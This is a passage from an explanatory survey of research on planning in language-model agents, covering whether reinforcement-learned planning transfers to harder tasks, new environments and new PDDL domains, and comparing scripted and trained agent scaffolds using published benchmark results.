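An orchestrator also has to decide when to stop. Zhang found no method that explicitly trains this decision, and the systems in the survey usually stop when an outside check accepts the answer or the agents reach a fixed limit. An ordinary outcome reward can still influence the decision, because ending the loop is one of the model's possible choices. But if extra searches carry no penalty and occasionally correct a wrong answer, training does little to encourage finishing early. Penalizing every subagent's steps would encourage it, but the early experiments in Crafter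 suggest that too large a penalty could teach the orchestrator to stop delegating altogether.

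## Whether learned plans generalise

Kimi K2.5 did poorly as an orchestrator when SwarmBench gave it unfamiliar tools and subagents. A trained agent may have learned something general about planning, or only habits that pay off where it practised. Its scores on tasks like the ones it trained on can't settle which. Researchers use three kinds of test that can say more:

- Harder tasks in the same environment. An agent that learned to book weekends in Lisbon has to book a tour of six cities on the same site.
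- New environments. The same agent has to tidy a simulated house, with different commands and different feedback. If it never trained there, the house is a held-out environment.
- New planning domains. The model gets a full set of unfamiliar rules, usually in PDDL, and has to write a whole plan without trying any of the actions.

All but one of the controlled experiments below used open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. The exception used a tiny model built for arithmetic. Evidence on the strongest commercial agents comes only from measurements of finished products.

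### Harder tasks in the same environment

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in five text environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions using a search engine), TextCraft (working out how to make Minecraft items) and BabyAI (moving around a grid to find objects). They sorted the tasks in each environment into easy and hard ones, according to how well the 7-billion-parameter model did before training, then trained one copy of the model on the easy tasks and another on the hard ones.

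These are the 7B model's scores on the hard tasks, out of 100:

| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |

Training on easy WebShop tasks produced 94% as much improvement as training on hard ones. The lowest proportion was 64%, for SearchQA. Training on easy tasks and then hard ones raised the TextCraft score further, to 64.0, but left the WebShop score at 77.5.

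However, the "hard" tasks were those an untrained model did badly on, and they didn't necessarily need longer plans. A model that hasn't learned how the shop works will fail many tasks that become routine once it has. Some of the gain also came from the model wandering less. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model needed 4.2 turns on average, down from 10.8.

Testing agents on larger puzzles than they were trained on is a stricter test of generalisation. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with Sokoban and MineSweeper in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, adding more boxes and more mines after training. Success rates fell as the puzzles grew, both with ordinary reinforcement learning and with their proposed method.

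### New environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five:

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
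| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Training on WebShop added 57.9 points there and an average of 4.8 points elsewhere. Across all five agents, the average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 in the held-out ones. Fifteen of the 20 held-out scores rose, but more than half of the net gain came from BabyAI, which seems easy to transfer to. On SearchQA and ALFWorld, training elsewhere made no difference on average or slightly lowered scores. Xi and colleagues point out that these two environments require a strict action format and give little feedback. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command.

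The largest transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop. In one example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pastes the shopper's entire request into the search bar and gets irrelevant products, while the model trained on SearchQA searches for the key details and finds the right item. This looks more like better searching than better planning.

The largest loss came after training on BabyAI, when the WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain the loss, because the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4.

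Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got a worse result with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban and SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory), and repeated each run three times. Of the 18 scores they report for environments not used in the reinforcement learning, 16 fell. In one case, training on ALFWorld cut the success rate on WebShop from 34.4% to 15.2%.

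The starting models probably explain part of the disagreement. Llama could hardly do WebShop or SciWorld, so Liu and colleagues prepared two starting versions. They trained one briefly with reinforcement learning on WebShop and gave the other supervised fine-tuning on examples from every environment except Sokoban. Much of the skill that later training damaged was therefore newly learned. Xi and colleagues started from the released Qwen models, so their experiment is a cleaner test of transfer, while the Llama experiment is more useful for studying forgetting.

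The choice of reward can also affect transfer. Training a 7B model with the densest TravelPlanner reward produced its best travel score but its worst average on factual questions.

### Training in several environments

One remedy for poor generalisation is to train the agent in more than one environment. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment until it stopped improving, then in a second, and did this for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. After training on WebShop and then TextCraft, the agent scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly more than an agent trained only on TextCraft, and still scored 86.3 on WebShop.

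Xi and colleagues describe the forgetting as minimal. The average score in the first environment fell by about two points, but agents trained on TextCraft first lost 4 to 9 points. Training in the second environment didn't always work well either. An agent trained on ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.6 on BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for an agent trained on BabyAI alone.

Agents kept a skill much better when they had trained on it directly than when they had gained it through transfer. The agent trained on TextCraft had gained some ability on WebShop, but later training on BabyAI cut its WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0. The WebShop score of an agent trained on WebShop itself stayed at 86.4 after the same BabyAI training.

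Supervised examples gave similar protection in the Llama experiments. After reinforcement learning on Sokoban, the WebShop success rate fell from 34.4% to 15.0% in the model trained without the examples, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in the model trained with them. The examples did not include Sokoban, and performance on that task held up less well in the model trained with them. Training on WebShop lowered that model's Sokoban success rate from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the other model's rate stayed at about 12.5%.

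Xi and colleagues trained agents in all five environments, either one after another or on a random mixture of tasks. The two methods gave similar results, although the agents trained in sequence sometimes forgot part of what they had learned on ALFWorld and SearchQA. The researchers tried only a few of the 120 possible orders.

If a developer knows which jobs an agent will do, the practical choice is to train it on all of them. This avoids the need to generalise, but if the agent is trained in all five environments, none of them can be used to test whether it generalises to a new one.

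### New planning domains

An agent in a new environment can try an action and see what happens. A PDDL problem is a purer test of planning, because it states all the rules and a validator can check the answer.

In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 40,000 problems with solutions from a classical planner, spread evenly over ten domains from a 2023 planning competition. They used supervised fine-tuning on this dataset to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write a plan when given the rules and a problem. On 1,000 new problems from the same ten domains, 82.9% of the model's plans were valid. The rate ranged from 16% in Satellite to 100% in two domains.

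They then gave it 250 problems from each of two new domains, Rover and Briefcase. It solved none of the 500. Its plans had correct syntax and seldom broke a rule, but they looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal.

One possible explanation is that the model had learned to copy the planner's style rather than to reach goals. To test this, Belcamino and colleagues took a model after one round of supervised training and trained it further with GRPO, using the validator VAL as the source of reward. A valid plan scored 1, a well-formed plan that stopped short of the goal scored 0.1, an unreadable plan scored 0, and a plan with an illegal action scored −0.1. The share of valid plans rose from 51.9% to 78.1% in the ten familiar domains but stayed at zero in the two new ones.

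I don't find this surprising. The problems used only ten sets of rules, and each set appeared in thousands of them. A model can do well on them by recognising the domain and recalling what usually works there. A plan produced that way earns the same reward from the validator as one produced by working out the consequences of the rules.

Two further experiments measured how much the model relied on the wording of the problems. In the first, Belcamino and colleagues replaced every name in a problem with a code such as `a_0` or `p_3`, choosing new codes for each problem. A model trained and tested on such problems wrote valid plans 71.4% of the time, 11.5 percentage points less than with ordinary names. The share of valid plans fell from 98% to 0% in the Maintenance domain but rose from 90% to 100% in Blocksworld.

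The other experiment changed only how the plans were written. A step such as `00100: (move truck1 depot1 depot2)` became `move truck1 depot1 depot2`, and a program restored the timestamp and brackets before validation. A model trained on plans in this shorter format scored 72.2%, and its Blocksworld score fell from 90% to 4%.

Both drops suggest that the model's skill was tied to particular wording, but the details are uncertain. Each result comes from one training run, and scores on even the ordinary version of Blocksworld went from 96% to 50% to 90% over successive rounds of training. The renaming also made two changes at once, removing the meaning of the words and stopping the model from using what it had learned about a name in earlier problems.

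The zero on new domains is a stronger result, but it comes from one very small model and two domains. Even if a model could plan in half of all new domains, it would fail on both of two randomly chosen domains a quarter of the time. Belcamino and colleagues suggest that transferable planning may need a larger model or many more training domains. Larger models such as GPT-5-mini solve easy Blocksworld problems without special training, but Blocksworld has been a textbook example for decades, so it is hardly new to a model trained on large amounts of public text.

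### Legal moves and useful moves

The small model seemed to learn which actions were legal in Rover and Briefcase, but not how to choose useful ones. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, found a similar split in Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model. They asked whether a model that learns to plan also learns an internal model of the domain, meaning a representation of which facts are true and which actions are possible.

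Copies of Gemma were fine-tuned on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, using three kinds of example. Some copies learned from a classical planner's solutions. Others learned from random walks, in which a program makes a few random legal moves and then sets the resulting arrangement as the goal. A third group learned from random walks that never returned to an earlier arrangement. All three groups solved at least 97% of new problems of the same size.

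Emami and colleagues then stopped the models partway through a plan and checked whether they gave every legal next action a higher probability than every illegal one. They also tested the models on problems with six to ten blocks. These are averages over three training runs:

| Training examples | Ranked all legal actions first (3–5 blocks) | Reached the goal, 6 blocks | 8 blocks | 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
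| Random walks | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks without repeats | 36% | 53% | 6% | 0% |
| Planner's solutions | 9% | 59% | 14% | 6% |

The models that were best at telling legal actions from illegal ones never reached a goal on the larger problems. More than half of their plans there consisted entirely of legal actions, so they were moving blocks around without building the required tower. The random walks may simply have been too short to teach anything else. They had two to five actions, which is enough to move only two blocks. (The gap between the other two rows is too small to mean much, because results with the planner's solutions varied widely from run to run.)

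Emami and colleagues also tested the models with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. After all three kinds of training, the probes classified actions as legal or illegal almost perfectly, and they stayed accurate on the larger problems. They were less accurate at identifying which block was on which.

A model can hold accurate information about a domain and still plan badly outside the range of its training. Emami and colleagues didn't run a causal test like Hanna and Ameisen's, so it isn't clear whether the models they studied used that information. Those models also had only supervised training. Reinforcement learning that rewards reaching goals might teach models to use the information more effectively when choosing actions.

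### Richer observations and written thoughts

Liu and colleagues compared their four training environments and found that training on SciWorld and Sokoban harmed other skills the least, while training on ALFWorld harmed them the most. Realism didn't explain the ranking. Sokoban is an abstract puzzle, yet agents trained on it kept a 13.0% success rate in SciWorld's simulated laboratory, compared with 10.0% for agents trained on ALFWorld's realistic chores.

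Two other features fitted better. SciWorld and Sokoban show the agent a lot of text at each step and require long sequences of actions. Observations averaged about 1,600 characters in ALFWorld and 2,900 to 3,100 in the other three environments.

Four environments are far too few to establish either pattern. The evidence on planning difficulty is especially weak. Liu and colleagues measured difficulty by the average number of turns per attempt, counting each failure as the maximum of 50, and three of the four environments averaged between 42 and 44 turns.

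They did test the amount of text directly, because a researcher can lengthen an observation without changing the task. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall. Averaged over the 15 combinations of starting model, training environment and test environment, the success rate outside the training environment was:

- 23.2% before reinforcement learning
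- 16.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning
- 19.2% after reinforcement learning with the added text

The extra text recovered about two-fifths of the loss, and success in the training environment stayed within about four points of what it had been without the text. That is a good result for such an easy change, but the agents still performed worse in other environments than they had before training. The result also doesn't show that they planned better, because they may have learned to ignore clutter, which would help on a crowded web page even if their plans were no better.

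Written thoughts sometimes helped agents on tasks they had not been trained on. Liu and colleagues trained two agents on ALFWorld, one that thought in text and one that did not. The agent without thoughts improved slightly more on ALFWorld (by 51 points instead of 47), but its success rate on WebShop was 0.8%, compared with 15.2% for the other agent. However, agents trained on WebShop did better at Sokoban without thoughts.

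This is a reason to be cautious about token penalties like the one in Crafter. Nobody tested those agents in another game, where the missing plans might have mattered.

### Learning across repeated attempts

An agent in an unfamiliar environment may need to use its first attempt to learn how things work. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives it no reason to do so, because each attempt is treated separately and a failed one receives no reward. LaMer, a method from Jiang and colleagues, gives the agent a reason to explore by linking up to three attempts at the same task. After a failure, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the next attempt begins with the earlier attempts and reflections in its context.

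An action then gets credit for later attempts as well as its own:

$$G^{(n)}_t = g^{(n)}_t + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g^{(m)}_0$$

Here $g^{(n)}_t$ is the usual discounted reward from turn $t$ to the end of attempt $n$, $g^{(m)}_0$ is the whole reward of a later attempt $m$, and $N$ is three. Jiang and colleagues normally set $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ to 0.6. If an agent fails twice and then succeeds on the third attempt, earning 1, its actions in the second attempt get 0.6 and those in the first get 0.36, ignoring any discount within attempts. Training can therefore reinforce a failed attempt in which the agent found something useful.

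They compared LaMer with GiGPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, giving both methods the same number of attempts per update:

| Task | GiGPO, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | GiGPO, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| WebShop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

LaMer's agents did worse than the others on the first attempt in two of the three tasks but overtook them by the second attempt. On the hardest versions of the games, they still led by about 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in MineSweeper.

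Jiang and colleagues trained agents on four kinds of ALFWorld chore and tested them on two others. LaMer raised the success rate from 58.1% to 81.0% on cooling an object and putting it away, and from 36.0% to 50.2% on moving two objects. However, the environment was the same as in training, and cooling an object closely resembles heating one, which was among the training chores. LaMer also raised the success rate by 22 points on cleaning an object, another training chore. The gains on new chores may therefore come from a better agent overall rather than a particular ability to transfer what it learned.

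LaMer took about twice as long to train, because linked attempts can't run at the same time. Its benefit also depends on the agent being able to start again, and a booking agent often can't.

### Hiding the rest of the task

Yang, Li and colleagues argue in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) that giving each subtask its own context, as an orchestrator does with subagents, can change what a model learns.

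In one experiment, small transformers were trained to evaluate expressions such as `add(square(double(2)), 1)`, keeping only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring that gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. Two kinds of model learned from the same worked solutions. The ordinary kind had the whole solution so far in its context at every step. The recursive kind opened a fresh context containing only the current subproblem, then passed the answer back.

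With enough training data, the recursive model and the ordinary model were both nearly perfect on new expressions like those in training. When the worked solution was 1.5 to 2 times as long as the longest in training, the recursive model got 99.6% right and the ordinary model 14.2%. Guessing among the ten possible answers would score about 10%. The recursive model's accuracy fell to 76.4% only on solutions more than five times the training limit, where some of the subproblems were also longer than any it had seen.

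The proposed reason is that a model given the full solution so far can learn a shortcut. Let $x$ be that solution and $\Pi(x)$ the part that belongs to the current subproblem. A recursive model's next output is $g(\Pi(x))$. If it gets a subproblem right once, it will get the same subproblem right inside any larger task, because the input to $g$ is identical. An ordinary model computes $f(x)$, so its answer can depend on anything in the surrounding text, and it may learn a simpler rule based on that text if the rule happens to fit the training data.

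Yang and colleagues tested this by planting shortcuts in the training data. In one version, a number from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer during training. When they broke that link, the ordinary model still gave the planted number in 92.7% of cases and was right in 7.0%. The recursive model, which had no access to the number while computing the final answer, was right in 87.3%. In all six versions, the ordinary model's accuracy was below 15% and the recursive model's was at least 86%.

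This could apply to planning. A hotel subagent whose only instruction is "two nights in Lisbon for under €480" gets the same text whether the stay is a weekend break or part of a month-long tour. An agent that handles the whole tour in one long conversation also has many irrelevant details in its context, which could influence its plan.

But arithmetic is an ideal case, because the answer to a subproblem never depends on what surrounds it. In travel planning, the right hotel may depend on a flight's arrival time, and a model choosing the hotel in isolation wouldn't have that time unless the orchestrator passed it on. The worked solutions also showed the models exactly how to split each expression, whereas an orchestrator has to learn this for itself. The mathematical guarantee covers new combinations of familiar subproblems, but not new kinds of subproblem. The experiments also didn't involve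 reinforcement learning or a large pre-trained model.

### The breadth of frontier agents

These narrow, fragile results are hard to square with the range of work that commercial agents now do.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, so it had to build new ones as models improved. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure had been about an hour. An agent can't do a day's skilled work without some way of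 deciding what to do next and recovering when it goes wrong, so these models can plan in some useful sense.

Circumstantial evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning helped. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that several measures of progress sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It linked the faster growth to spending on reinforcement learning and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once such training took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, still equals about tenfold growth a year.

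None of this shows that learned planning generalises, because the laboratories also changed pre-training data, tools and scaffolds, among other things, over the same period. Any of these changes could help an agent finish a longer task. A model that knows more about software also needs less planning to repair it.

Outsiders also don't know which environments the laboratories trained on. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and laboratories have good reason to train heavily on software because programs can check the results. A 27-hour result might therefore be closer to the WebShop experiment, where practice on easy tasks carried over to hard ones, than to success in a held-out environment. Epoch AI similarly cautions that its findings come mainly from programming and mathematics, and that work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

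A broad training mixture could also produce broad competence with little transfer. Xi and colleagues got good results in all five of the environments they trained in. If a laboratory does the same with thousands of environments, nearly all ordinary jobs will resemble something in the mixture. Whether the agent is generalising or has practised something similar may not matter to a user with an ordinary job, but it matters a good deal for unusual work, where the small models did worst.

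A laboratory could separate these explanations by testing one model before and after its agent training, with the same scaffold, in environments that the laboratory could show were absent from the training data. Even then, a gain might mean only that the model had become more reliable at things it could already do. Researchers still dispute whether this explains gains in the environments where agents did train.

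## Scripted and learned planning compared directly

A company that wants a booking agent could write a planning script around an existing model, or train the model on booking tasks and run it in a plain loop. Published results rarely show which would work better, because the trained agent usually also has a newer model, different tools or a bigger budget.

The controlled experiments below used open models with 1.5 to 120 billion parameters and commercial models such as GPT-5-mini. The best-known case for training comes from OpenAI, which discloses little about how it trained its agent.

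### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair test compares two copies of the same model, one guided by a programmer's script and the other trained with reinforcement learning. Both get the same tools, the same new tasks and the same limit on tokens or money. Without that limit, a script can score higher by making extra model calls, as Tree of Thoughts does.

Two more runs make the test more useful. The untrained model in a plain loop provides a baseline, and the trained model inside the script shows whether the gains from training and scripting add together.

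The cost of training belongs in the comparison too. If both agents succeed equally often, the number of tasks after which training pays for itself is

$$N = \frac{C_{\text{train}} - C_{\text{script}}}{c_{\text{script}} - c_{\text{train}}}$$

where $C$ is the one-off cost of building an agent and $c$ is the cost of running it on one task. If training costs €5,000 more than writing the script and saves 10 cents per trip, the company has to book 50,000 trips to break even.

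Headline results often don't meet these conditions. In February 2025, OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with citations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks taught the agent to plan, backtrack and react to what it found. It scored 67.4% on GAIA, a set of real-world questions that require tools, compared with 63.6% for the previous best system. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, it scored 26.6%, compared with 9.1% for OpenAI's earlier model o1.

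Deep research ran on a version of o3, a newer model that was not yet public. It could also browse and run Python during the exam, while OpenAI lists no tools for the other models. Its lead therefore combines the effects of a better base model, extra tools and training in planning. Testing o3 with the same tools before its browsing training, and again inside a good script, would separate these effects, but the announcement includes neither result.

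### The practitioners' case for training

Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led Deep Research at OpenAI, explained their approach three weeks after its launch in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. Tobin had previously worked at a startup that built agents as a graph of operations, in which a language model made some of the decisions. This produced prototypes quickly, but the agents broke down in real use because nobody could anticipate every situation. The models also made poor decisions within the graph, because they had been trained only on similar tasks and not on those decisions themselves. Tobin concluded that developers get much better results by training a model directly for the outcome they want.

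Fulford doubted that anyone could script a program as flexible as deep research, which changes its strategy when a web page contains something unexpected. A script for the Lisbon trip might handle a sold-out hotel but have no branch for an airline strike.

Neither recommends training for everything. Fulford said that a script makes sense for a predictable workflow. Tobin said that hard rules, such as keeping the model out of a certain database, belong in hand-written code. By that advice, a booking agent's €900 limit should be in the scaffold even if the agent is trained. Tobin also called high-quality training data one of the keys to deep research's success, and said training suits any use for which a developer can define a reward.

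This testimony comes from people promoting their own product, and they gave no measurements of a scripted version. Tobin had, however, worked on both kinds of agent.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Tobin's argument resembles one that the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton made in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argues that building human knowledge into AI helps at first but later holds progress back, while general methods keep improving as computing gets cheaper. Chess researchers, for example, tried for years to encode an expert's understanding of the game, but a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Sutton sees the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

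Sutton's essay doesn't clearly favour learned planning over scripted planning, because he names two methods that scale, search and learning, and a classical PDDL planner is a search program. His argument counts more against hand-written advice about how to plan, such as a rule that the agent must look for flights before hotels. He also accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, which may be all that matters to a company choosing an agent for next year.

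Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, questions part of the history, because the winning chess program also relied on expert knowledge. In a blog post on the essay, Peike Li quotes Sutton's September 2025 objection that language models learn from training data and not from experience. Reinforcement learning on task outcomes partly answers that objection, because the model learns from its own attempts.

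A more practical objection to training is that it needs tasks a program can check and a great many attempts at them. Chess and Go allow both, but attempts on a live booking site are slow and cost real money.

Training also can't guarantee valid plans, as the small Qwen3 model's failures in PDDL domains showed. A validator can check every plan, but the guarantee then comes from the scaffold.

### Adding modules to a trained model

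Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpec*, came close to the four-run test described above. They used DeliveryBench, a simulation of courier work in which an agent's score is its hourly profit, and trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on it. One copy learned with ordinary GRPO. The other learned with SUPO, a variant in which the model summarises its history every eight actions and continues from the summary. They then ran the untrained model and both trained ones with the same add-ons:

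| Scaffold | Untrained | GRPO | SUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | −3.07 | 5.80 | 5.48 |
| Debate between several model calls | −3.20 | 7.87 | 6.56 |
| ReAct | 0.00 | 5.62 | 5.83 |
| ReAct with a running cheat sheet | −2.89 | 5.02 | 8.27 |
| ReAct with MemoryBank (records, summaries and insights) | 2.90 | 4.03 | 7.07 |
| ReAct with the OpenClaw agent's memory system | 3.36 | 4.79 | 6.57 |

With the model held constant, GRPO training alone raised the profit by 8.87, while the best scripted add-on for the untrained model raised it by 6.43. But the training used this same benchmark, and the scores don't account for the resources used for training.

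Every version of ReAct slightly lowered the GRPO model's profit and raised the SUPO model's. Chen and colleagues think the GRPO model had adapted to the input format used in its training, so unfamiliar notes didn't help it, whereas the SUPO model's training had included summaries. They recommend training a model with the scaffold it will use.

However, debate raised the GRPO model's profit to 7.87, so a trained model can benefit from a scaffold it was not trained with. Debate did not change the memory format, which fits the paper's explanation. The table does not show how much results vary between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

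The base model also matters a lot in DeliveryBench. GPT-5 mini earned 8.54 with plain ReAct and 30.67 with ReAct and MemoryBank. Most of the second agent's large lead over the trained Qwen3 models probably comes from the base model, so it doesn't show that scripts are far better.

### A trained orchestrator in a PDDL pipeline

In La Malfa and colleagues' PDDL pipeline, a prompted commercial model chooses which repair agent to call next, and the user pays for every choice. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) replaced that model with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which they trained with supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning.

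GPT-5-mini ran the pipeline on problems from 11 domains, and the researchers kept the roughly 200 runs that ended in a plan the validator accepted. They rephrased descriptions and renamed objects to turn these into about 5,000 runs, and a language model selected the best 2,000 or so. Llama then learned to read the current files and error messages and output a single token, the number of the next agent. Three fixed rules make about a third of all decisions, covering obvious choices such as stopping when the plan is valid.

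All the orchestrators in the test chose from the same 21 agents:

| Measure | GPT-5-mini, prompted | Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | Llama, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on PlanBench | 91.6% | 97.8% | 94.9% |
| Success on Natural Plan | 51.5% | 91.7% | 88.8% |
| Success on classical puzzles | 93.0% | 93.0% (some puzzles only) | 95.8% |
| Orchestration cost per task | $0.18–0.22 | $0.06–0.08 | $0.004 |

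Training took about six hours on eight A100 graphics processors. If each costs $2 an hour to rent, training cost $96. The lower running cost would make up for that after about 550 tasks compared with GPT-5-mini, or about 1,700 compared with Gemini. Including the cost of collecting the examples would raise both task counts.

This test kept the tools and tasks the same but changed the model. The baselines did not include an untrained Llama and lacked the three fixed rules, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training. GPT-5-mini's score on Natural Plan also looks suspiciously low, since Mangannavar and colleagues describe those tasks as largely solvable by leading models without help.

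"Success" here means only that the validator accepted the plan for the pipeline's own PDDL files, which could describe the wrong problem.

With training on only seven domains, success rates in the other four stayed within about 5 to 8 points of those in familiar domains, whereas the small Qwen3 planner scored zero in new domains. Llama probably does better because it only has to choose the next repair, while a classical planner still searches for the plan.

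### Hints that disappear after training

A developer can also use part of a scaffold during training and remove it afterwards. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PATS*, did this with a changing list of written tips, such as how to carry out a type of chore or which mistakes to avoid. It works as follows:

1. The model learns from examples how to use tips in its prompt. The list itself starts empty.
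2. The model makes eight attempts at each task with the current tips.
3. GRPO updates the weights, using only the environment's rewards.
4. Meanwhile, a program compares the successful and failed attempts, and a second language model proposes changes to the tips. It adds tips for types of task that the model rarely completes, revises them where success is mixed, and trims them where the model usually succeeds.
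5. A checker rejects changes with too little evidence behind them, and the next cycle uses the updated list.

After 150 cycles, the developer discards the tips. Their purpose is to give GRPO a mixture of successes and failures to compare.

On ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 89.3% of tasks without any tips, compared with 71.7% after plain GRPO. On WebShop, the figures were 78.4% and 57.6%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 67.9% to 80.7% on ALFWorld, but its gain on WebShop was smaller than the variation between its three training runs.

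Giving the tips back to the trained models changed their ALFWorld scores by less than two points, so the models barely depended on them after training. SkillRL, which keeps its tips after training, reached 91.4% on ALFWorld with the larger model but used almost three times as many tokens.

Some of the benefit came from the preparation in step 1. When Shi and colleagues gave the smaller model that preparation but no tips during reinforcement learning, it reached 73.6%. The tips therefore account for about 7 of the 13 points it gained over plain GRPO. Editing the tips in parallel adds no time, but the second model uses computing power that plain GRPO doesn't need.

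### Scaffold code learned from failures

In *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the code around the model without changing its weights. Their system starts with a program that can call the model and the tools but has no strategy. It tries training tasks until it has collected a batch of four or eight failures, depending on the benchmark.

A log records which functions ran in each failed attempt. A commercial model, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6-terra, then rewrites some of those functions or adds new ones, up to a total of ten. The revised program retries the failed tasks. From time to time, the system tests the program on 50 separate tasks and goes back to the last accepted version if the success rate has fallen.

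The finished program competed with a plain loop in which the model chose every tool call. Both used the same models and tools, and could make at most 50 model calls per task:

| Benchmark | Model | Plain loop | Learned code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | gpt-oss-120b | 40.0% | 49.3% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | gpt-oss-20b | 40.0% | 39.3% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3.5-4B | 12.0% | 29.3% |
| WebArena-Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 30.0% | 45.3% |
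| WebArena-Verified | gpt-oss-20b | 12.7% | 44.7% |
| WebArena-Verified | Qwen3.5-4B | 6.7% | 45.3% |

The learned code also made 76% to 92% fewer calls to the model. Each test had only 50 tasks, and the margin of error for the learned code is about 12 or 13 points, so only the larger gaps are convincing.

On WebArena-Verified, the success rate was almost the same with all three models, which suggests that success depended mostly on the program. With gpt-oss-20b, the program called the model an average of 1.8 times per task, compared with 22.3 for the plain loop. It had come to include separate handlers for different shopping, forum and map tasks. Li and colleagues balanced the types of task across the training and test sets, so these handlers may be of little use on an unfamiliar website.

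Running costs were 74% to 99% lower than for the plain loop, excluding the cost of the commercial model that wrote the code. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a developer has to reuse the program enough to recover this expense. They didn't train a model on the same 200 tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether what an agent learns is better stored in code or in weights.

### A model that designs the workflow

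In *FlowSteer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, first released in February 2026 and since revised), a trained designer model writes a new script for each problem in the form of a workflow diagram. The designer starts with an empty diagram and a list of 12 building blocks, including planning, writing a program, testing and revising. In each turn it makes one edit, such as adding a block or rewriting a block's prompt, and receives feedback that includes any errors. When the designer finishes, a separate executor model runs the workflow and produces the answer.

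GRPO trains only the designer. A correct answer earns a reward only if the workflow also meets certain structural requirements, which discourages trivial designs.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 60.9% alone and 70.3% with AFlow, a method that searches automatically for a good workflow. As FlowSteer's executor, it scored 71.8% with an untrained designer and 81.3% with one trained by reinforcement learning. The training therefore contributed 9.5 of the 20.4 points gained over GPT-4o-mini alone.

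A 9-point difference on 128 problems is slightly too small to rule out chance at the usual 95% level, but the trained designer also beat the untrained one by 4 to 20 points on all four coding benchmarks. The comparison with GPT-4o-mini alone doesn't equalize compute at run time, because a workflow can call the executor many times.

The designer also improved the results of executors it wasn't trained with. Zhang and colleagues trained one designer with gpt-oss-120b as its executor, then used it unchanged with six models. Their average score over twelve benchmarks rose from 69.0% to 81.1%. Even Claude Opus 4.5 improved, from 78.4% to 87.2%. The benchmarks are all questions, maths problems or programming tasks, so they don't test whether the designer can plan for an environment that changes while the agent works.

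### The two approaches side by side

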